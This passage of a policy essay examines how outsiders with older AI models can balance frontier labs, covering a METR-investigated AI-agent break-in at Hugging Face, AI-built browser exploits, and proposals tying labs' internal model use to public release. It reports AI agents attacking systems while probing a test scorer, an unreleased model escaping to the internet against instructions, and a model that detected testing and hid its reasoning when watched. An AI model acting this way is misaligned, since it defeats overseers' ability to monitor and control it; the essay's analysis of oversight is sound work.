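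OpenAI also set the limits of the outside inquiry. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at the company for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of its own systems. It could also redact non-public information, though METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report marks an omission. The material was so extensive that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

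### What the case can show

Hugging Face's defenders detected and investigated an attack by a newer, hidden model using an older one, so being a generation behind doesn't always make defence hopeless. The case doesn't show that such defenders can keep an attacker out, since the agents got in and moved between several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend.

A group trying to blackmail Hugging Face or wreck its systems with the same model would probably have done more damage than these agents did, and tried harder to go unnoticed. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. They also got in one another's way, and some refused to join the attack.

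It's unclear how much the defenders did to end the attack. OpenAI credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its systems. But METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons it couldn't determine, so the attack may have been weakening anyway.

Hugging Face is unusually well equipped to defend itself because it has AI specialists on staff and the machines to run a large model. One reader of its disclosure asked whether organisations without such hardware were left vulnerable. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four small machines at an affordable price. Even if that is right, an organisation also needs someone who knows how to use the model, and few hospitals have such a person on call at weekends.

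We also know about this case because the victim noticed the attack, so it doesn't show how often victims fail to notice. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, an investigator who worked on METR's report calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

Some defences depend little on having the newest model. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but the remedies are old, such as isolating systems that run untrusted code and giving each account only the access it needs. A panel summarised in IST's *Two sandbox escapes, one coalition and 622 patches* similarly blamed company safeguards, human oversight and slow patching more than the models. Defenders can improve all of these except the safeguards on somebody else's model.

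### What an older model misses

Repairing software is harder than investigating a break-in, because the defender has to find flaws before anyone has used them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and any one of them would let an attacker in. The defender finds and repairs each flaw with probability d, and the attacker independently finds each with probability a. The attacker's chance of finding at least one unrepaired flaw is

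1 − (1 − a(1 − d))¹⁰⁰.

If the attacker finds half of all flaws, a defender who repairs 95% of them still has a 92% chance of being open to attack. Repairing 99% reduces this to 39%, and repairing 99.9% to 5%.

This overstates the danger when both sides use the same model, because the attacker will mostly find flaws the defender has already fixed. A newer model takes away that protection by finding kinds of flaws the older one misses. But real programs have several layers of defence, so an attacker usually needs more than one flaw.

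A thorough search can still leave many flaws unfound. Mozilla had already examined the code of its web browser, Firefox, with several generations of frontier models. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that OpenAI's researchers then used GPT-6 Cyber, a model available only to selected security specialists, and found 81 more flaws, all of which Mozilla rated critical. In Linux, the operating system that runs many of the world's servers, GPT-6 Cyber produced working attacks for 948 flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same tools.

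These are OpenAI's own results. GPT-6 Cyber is also a specialist, so a new general-purpose model might find fewer weaknesses. But a ratio of almost six to one is large for models one generation apart. A defender who has fixed everything GPT-5.6 Sol can find could still have many weaknesses that an attacker with GPT-6 Cyber would find.

### Protection and balance

A lab can protect defenders by lending them its stronger model. Anthropic gave Mozilla an early version of Mythos Preview, and the next Firefox release fixed 271 flaws found with it. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

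This arrangement gives Mozilla some lasting protection, since the 271 repairs would stay in the browser even if Anthropic ended it the next day. But it doesn't balance power between them, because Mozilla needs further access to find whatever the next model can find, and Anthropic decides whether to grant it. If Anthropic became the attacker, Mozilla would keep its repairs but lose its source of new ones, while Anthropic would have both the stronger model and a good idea of what Mozilla had failed to find.

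Lending also doesn't reach everybody in time. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users only after the attack. When commercial models blocked its investigation during the emergency, Hugging Face needed an exception and didn't have one. It now advises other defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before an incident.

Shared security repairs may be creating a more permanent dependence. Saini's *Security and Vendor response* describes companies that pool the flaws found by frontier models in private clearing houses, then give repaired software to paying subscribers or approved partners before telling the public. They have a good reason for secrecy, since an attacker can turn a published repair into an attack within hours. But a small charity that uses the same free software and pays nobody gets repairs last. In *a year to fix security*,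 the programmer jyn credits Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak with much good work, and notes that both became paid products after the initial funding.

The labs' programmes are still worth having, because a bank that stayed independent by refusing to use Mythos Preview would have been easier to hack. Defenders can also depend less on the labs by learning to do the work themselves. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the company's success both to better models and to its own much improved methods, which it can use with any model.

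### Strength in numbers

Organisations outside the labs have advantages that a model's score doesn't measure. A lab has limited staff and chips, so it can examine only some of the world's systems, while every organisation can examine its own. A bank has its source code, its records and engineers who remember why an odd setting is there. It can test its network openly and disconnect part of it at the first sign of trouble. An attacker has to work out much of what the bank already knows, and do so from outside without being noticed.

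Outsiders together also have a lot of computing power, and repeated attempts can partly make up for a weaker model. If an older model has a 1% chance of finding a flaw in one attempt, it has a 63% chance of finding it at least once in 100 independent attempts and a 95% chance in 300. But if the model can't find the flaw at all, extra attempts don't help. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 difficult attack tasks in Anthropic's tests. The older GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face had used, didn't succeed on those tasks. More computing power might have changed that, or it might only have produced more failures.

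An author at RAND, an American policy research organisation, argues that much of AI's power already lies behind the frontier, in millions of models, agents and applications that no government can track. On this view, AI is powerful because machines can copy ordinary intelligence cheaply, run it quickly and give it an enormous memory, and when such systems spread and work together, they can do things no single model can. The author calls this a distributed superintelligence and thinks it is already here.

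Some evidence suggests that a lot of AI use takes place outside the leading labs' products. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* claims that open-weight models now process most of the text that AI systems handle in production. This measures use, not performance, and probably leaves out the labs' internal use.

The Hugging Face attack supports the claim about systems working together. METR found that agents on the shared message board reached results that none could have reached alone. But those agents were copies of a few models, working on similar problems and able to read one another's messages. Millions of separate AI systems belonging to banks, schools and criminals have no common purpose, and calling them a "superintelligence" is misleading unless somebody can direct them towards a shared goal. The public can't use them as a counterweight to a lab just because they exist.

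The RAND publication doesn't offer them as one. It treats widespread AI as a neglected danger and asks governments to extend regulation beyond the frontier labs. An optimist who accepts its account of where the power lies also has to deal with the danger.

### When diffusion arms attackers

Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's public code before the fixed browser reaches its roughly 200 million users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could build an attack in that interval that stole files from anyone who opened a malicious web page. Building the attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

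The attack worked on all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the researchers gave the model simple tools, public information and an initial instruction, and it did the rest without help. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that each attack took 12 to 48 hours. The attack also required a serious, unpublished flaw, which the open-weight model found even though Mozilla had already searched the browser with some of the strongest models in the world.

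The experiment took place in a laboratory, and Mozilla fixed the unpublished flaw two days before the report appeared. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on the attempt. The danger therefore varies considerably between programs, but Firefox users couldn't have avoided it by updating promptly, because the fix wasn't yet available.

Wide access to models helps both attackers and defenders, but attackers can often act on it faster. An attacker needs one working method and nobody's approval, while a defender has to write the repair, test it, distribute it and wait for people to install it. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites experts who expect AI to favour defenders eventually, after two to three years in which attackers automate first. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects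 new software to benefit most. A lot of older software, such as the programs inside household devices, has no team to repair it, and some can't be repaired at all.

Defenders can shorten the interval or make it less useful. Thomas explains in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla now plans to time some fixes so that the clues needed for a complete attack aren't all visible at once. Mozilla can do this without a better model or any lab's permission, so it helps balance power between the labs and everyone else.

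The victims of such attacks are mostly other outsiders. A thief with GLM-5.3 can rob people who use a browser, but this doesn't restrain OpenAI or Anthropic. It may make the public more dependent on them, because frightened organisations will want the best protection available and the labs sell it. Governments might respond by restricting open-weight models. That could slow some new attackers, but existing copies couldn't be recalled, and defenders would lose access to the kind of model Hugging Face used when the commercial ones wouldn't help.

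Outsiders also depend on a lab's decisions for access to open-weight models. Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and gave chosen security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A lab could also decide not to release the weights of its next model. People who already had the old model would keep it, but they would fall further behind with each generation.

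### Customers, workers and voters

The public's other powers come from the labs' need for money, labour and permission to build. People can use these powers without a good model, but each power weakens if a lab relies less on the people who provide what it needs.

Customers can change a lab's behaviour when they know about it and have somewhere else to go. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, recalls that Anthropic had a policy that could secretly worsen its model's answers to people who seemed to be training a competing system. Researchers protested and the company reversed it. Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its to make, and warns of a "permissioned frontier" where a few people decide who may take part. Public criticism worked quickly, but only after people found out about the policy.

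Staff have the most direct influence over a lab. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had dismissed, and he was back within days. However, employees who own shares in a lab may often side with it against the public. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. The company let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025.

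Workers outside the labs can restrict how their employers use AI. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that prevents studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts. If enough professions did the same, labs would lose some business. But a strike at a film studio doesn't affect how a lab uses a model it keeps for its own research, and workers can no longer strike effectively once AI can replace them.

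Voters can elect governments that will use their power over the labs, and they can oppose data centres planned for their own area. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre after residents protested about its use of water and electricity. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits. One town can rarely stop a company that has a choice of sites, so voters need rules that cover a whole state or country.

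All of these powers work slowly. A strike or an election takes months, while the agents broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems in two days. Defenders with older models therefore need to keep hospitals, banks and power stations running until slower institutions can respond, but they don't need to defeat a lab by themselves. Some precautions, such as offline backups and equipment that staff can operate by hand, work against an attacker with any model. Older models can help with much of the rest if somebody notices the attack and can find out who is responsible.

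## Rules that would let labs build only on models the public already has

Defenders have a chance against a lab's hidden model if they are one generation behind it, but may have none if they are three behind. In late 2026 three writers proposed rules that would make it harder for a lab to get that far ahead in private. All three proposals would restrict using a new model to build the next one, and two would also require the lab to release the new model.

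### The proposals and their reasons

Dario Amodei published his second essay on pacing on 30 November, with five principles for laws on companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises them:

- Labs would assess risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
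- Government agencies or accredited outsiders would test and audit models, and the authorities could block a model's release, training or internal use if its risks were unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each lab with nearly the same access as employees.
- After a large gain in capability, a lab would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait.
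- The authorities could stop a lab from training or deploying a model whose safety and security did not match its capability.

The waiting period is meant to keep people involved in AI development. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei thinks models can't yet build their successors without human help but may soon be able to. If each new model were put to work on the next as soon as its training ended, researchers would have little time to study any of them. He argues that even a short delay would prevent this.

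Amodei still rejects a full pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that labs can build it safely. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) cites critics who find his plan too weak. One of them, Representative Greg Casar, has proposed with Senator Bernie Sanders a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

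Anthropic is trying its own 14-day wait, which starts when training ends and applies to models that advance the frontier. During the wait, Anthropic can use a model for safety and security research if it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. Neither this wait nor the longer one Amodei recommends would require a lab to release anything. A lab could wait 90 days and then use the model to build its successor, without releasing either.

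In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wants to close this gap in the plan. He supports the waiting period but would require every lab in the industry to offer its model to the public during it, so that labs could build successors only with models the public had already had for at least 90 days. He expects the rule to help labs improve alignment through repeated releases, alert the public and governments to what AI can do, keep the leading company from gaining too much power, and weaken the race between labs.

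Patel thinks the gap will grow without such a rule, because releasing a model is a lot of work. A lab has to build classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests), design interfaces, make secure arrangements with cloud partners and deal with legal questions. It also has to train the model in everyday skills, such as making slides, that AI research doesn't require. This slows the lab's research. Releases may also become unpopular if each one threatens the jobs of another group of office workers, and a lab could avoid the backlash by keeping its models private. The income from today's models also looks small compared with what the first company to reach superintelligence might earn. Under Patel's rule, a lab that didn't release a model couldn't use it to build the next one.

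Brinton, who estimated Anthropic's average gap at about 5 points, had proposed a simpler rule on 24 November. Labs could use only publicly released models for internal research and development, with no waiting period. He argues that the lag in releases makes AI progress less transparent and needlessly intensifies the arms race. If an intelligence explosion is coming, he hopes outsiders can at least witness it. He concedes that his rule wouldn't slow AI enough by itself, but he argues that it is clear, wouldn't cripple the labs' revenue and would let the United States keep its lead over China.

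### Models A, B and C

Suppose a lab finishes training model A today and needs two months to build each new model with the help of the last one. If the law doesn't link research to release, the lab releases each model four months after finishing it, about as long as Anthropic held back Mythos. If the law does link them, the lab spends one month on safeguards and then releases the model. The table shows the month of each event, assuming for now that the lab waits to start each new model until the law allows it to use its newest one.

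| Event | No rule | Amodei's wait of 90 days | Brinton's rule | Patel's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public gets A | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A may help build B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The lab finishes B | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| The public gets B | 6 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| B may help build C | 2 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| The lab finishes C | 4 | 10 | 6 | 12 |

Without a rule, the lab uses A to help build B, and B to help build C, before the public has either. The public gets A in the month the lab finishes C. Under Patel's rule, the lab finishes C in month 12, when the public has had B for five months. Amodei's wait slows the lab almost as much, but the public gets B before the lab finishes C only because this lab chooses to keep releasing its models. Brinton's rule also gets B to the public before the lab finishes C, and it delays research much less.

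Patel's rule doesn't remove the gap, however. The lab has B for a month before releasing it, and it can start building C with A's help in month 6, without waiting for the release. If this takes three months instead of two, the lab finishes C in month 9, only two months after the public gets B.

If the lab refused to release B, it would have C in month 9 while the public had only A. This is the same two-model gap as without a rule, but the lab would reach it five months later, using only a research tool that the public also had. It could keep building hidden models with A's help but not B's, so the better B is at research, the more the lab would lose by hiding it.

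How much building with an older model handicaps a lab depends on how fast models improve. At the trend since 2024, models gain less than 4 points on Epoch's index in 90 days. At Anthropic's recent pace, they gain about 7.5 points, nearly a generation, so the handicap would be more serious.

### Models that seem too dangerous to release

Labs already restrict some models because of what users might do with them. In April 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and chemistry, and offered it only to vetted customers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, believes the leading developers are genuinely worried about what their models can do, according to Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, a Bulgarian article based on reporting by TIME.

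Patel wants labs to make a model honest and build safeguards against bioweapons and cyberattacks before they release it. If they can't make it safe enough, he thinks they may keep it private but shouldn't build with it. He says a lab that keeps such a model private and still builds with it is like someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with a baby.

He argues that the problems a lab must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before trusting the model to build its successor. If the lab's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch a group of agents corrupting the next model's training data. The agents could also leave weaknesses in the sandbox that let later models escape.

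There is good evidence that labs' internal use of unreleased models is dangerous. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on the public code-sharing site GitHub. A more capable model could do subtler damage by falsifying results or steering researchers towards dead ends. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that labs have repeatedly failed to deploy internal safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

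But Patel's claim about a subset is too strong, because a model can be dangerous in different ways. A model that does whatever its user asks is dangerous to release because some users will ask for a weapon. Wildeford points out that scientific research and making a bioweapon look very similar, so even a good monitor may not be able to tell which one a stranger is doing. A lab can much more easily find out what its own researchers are doing, so it can consistently think a model is safe for a small, trusted team but too dangerous for the public. If the lab fears that the model will deceive its monitors, the distinction between a trusted team and the public no longer helps, and Patel's argument is convincing.

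Another difficulty is that Patel's rule rewards early release. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that outside testers found that OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released the model even though the testers had reported that they could not judge its safety. If release started the 90 days, a lab in that position would be under even more pressure to release.

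The rule therefore needs a separate safety standard for release, enforced by someone other than the lab. Amodei's principles would provide one. Even so, labs might become less willing to hold a model back voluntarily. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, and under Patel's rule that decision would also have stopped it from using those models to build their successors.

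### What foreign rivals would gain

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the American labs closely. The essay calls following closely "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Drafting includes distillation, copying efficient methods that American labs have already proved, and training on similar data. The essay concludes that if American labs delayed their releases, they would probably keep their lead over China and might extend it.

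An argument against Patel and Brinton's rules is that they could help foreign labs. In the example above, the rules bring A's release forward from month 4 to month 1, so foreign labs could start learning from it three months earlier. Those labs wouldn't have to follow the American rules and could use their own hidden models as they liked.

Patel replies that the released models could refuse to do frontier AI research, so foreign rivals couldn't use an American model to build their next one while its maker was still waiting. This would help if the refusals held, but rivals could still distil the model's other skills. As separate measures against this danger, Amodei supports restrictions on exporting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3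 steps to pace AI development*.

ChinaTalk also offers some support for a slowdown. It expects limits on compute or automated research to shrink American labs' lead but probably not erase it, because China is short of chips and each further step in capability takes several times more compute. However, the essay treats such limits and release delays as separate scenarios, while Patel's rule would both limit automated research and bring releases forward. American labs would therefore lose more of their lead than from the limit alone. They could probably absorb this loss with a lead of six months, but much less comfortably with a lead of three.

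### What counts as a public model

A lab could try to satisfy the rule with a limited or weakened release. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, records that in mid-2026 more than 100 American institutions had access to Claude Mythos, while ordinary customers had neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol. If access for chosen institutions counted as public deployment, the rule would do very little for anyone else.

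Patel plainly means wider access than that, but he accepts a version with more safeguards. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable had also been available to the public. The public would then have most of the model's general ability, but not the skills that the safeguards block.

Labs could also weaken the public version by charging a very high price, setting low usage limits, or selling a smaller model distilled from the original under the same name. Model names are unreliable anyway. For example, Anthropic presented Claude Sonnet 5, despite its higher number, as a cheaper and faster version of Opus 4.8. A useful definition would probably require labs to sell the same underlying model to ordinary customers in practical quantities, with refusals only for reasons a regulator accepted.

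The law would also have to define what counts as a new model. If a lab releases B and then keeps training its internal copy on the company's own code, the two versions gradually diverge. With no limit on such changes, the lab could do its research with a much better model that still counted as B. But if every small change started another 90 days, the lab could hardly improve its tools.

### Checking what happens inside

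Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that it had delayed training its next model, since nobody outside saw the original date or will see the day training starts. It makes a similar complaint about the 14-day wait, because safety work is exempt and Anthropic itself decides which work is for safety and which for capability. Some work is for both, such as a program that runs experiments faster.

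A rule linked to release is easier to check in one respect, because everyone can see when a model goes on sale and the 90 days begin. But outsiders still can't see which model the lab uses for research. An engineer could ask B for ideas and have A carry them out, or use B to write training data for C and call this safety work.

Amodei would rely on the embedded evaluators, who he believes could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. They would have a lot to examine, since Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's code. If the company kept reliable records of which version of Claude wrote each piece, the evaluators could look for forbidden uses. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that labs haven't given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.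 He also doubts that written risk reports would be hard to game, noting that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's SB 53 and another that it treats as its real policy.

### The effect on balance among the labs

If every lab obeyed it, Patel's rule would make it harder for one lab to get far ahead of the others. The leader couldn't keep using each private model to build a better one. Its rivals could study each model for at least 90 days before the leader used it to build a successor. If the public version did not refuse to help with AI research, rivals could also use it in their own work. The law would then have to bar them from doing so until the model's maker could.

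Labs with more chips would keep their advantage under the rule, and it could also penalise caution. If two labs finish equally good models on the same day, and one releases immediately while the other spends two months on safeguards, the first can start building with its model two months earlier. Officials who delayed a lab's release would also delay its research, which would give them considerable influence over which lab led.

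A lab is unlikely to adopt the rule alone. Rodriguez argues that every week a company holds back lets its rivals win customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Anthropic has acted alone to some extent, but its 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days it wants the law to impose on everyone. A voluntary promise would mostly put the lab that kept it at a disadvantage, whereas a law with effective inspection would probably help stop any of the largest labs from pulling ahead of the others.

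### The effect on balance with the public

Governments, researchers and customers would have at least 90 days to examine some version of every model that helps build another, including models a lab would otherwise have hidden. They might then notice faults before later models inherited them. Officials could also judge more easily how fast AI was improving, which they need to know to use their legal powers in time.

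The public would gain much less power, because Patel's rule restricts only the building of successors. As soon as B was finished, a lab could use it to search for flaws in a bank's software, trade on financial markets or plan a lobbying campaign. Brinton's rule covers all internal research and development, but it might not prevent these uses either. The safeguards needed for release would also remove some of the hacking skills that the bank would need to find its own flaws first.

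Customers would also still depend on the lab's service. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a different arrangement that would give them models they could keep. Labs that wanted antitrust protection to cooperate on security would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Because a lab couldn't withdraw a model once it was released, it would probably release only models well behind its best internal ones. Mandatory disclosure of internal models and early access for defenders could also help outsiders without requiring general release.

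Amodei's plan to let authorities block a model's internal use is the most direct check these essays propose on what a lab can do to outsiders. It could apply to hacking or market manipulation as well as to AI research, and it doesn't depend on the public having an equally good model. The authorities would still have to find out about the misuse in time, and they would be deciding on the public's behalf.
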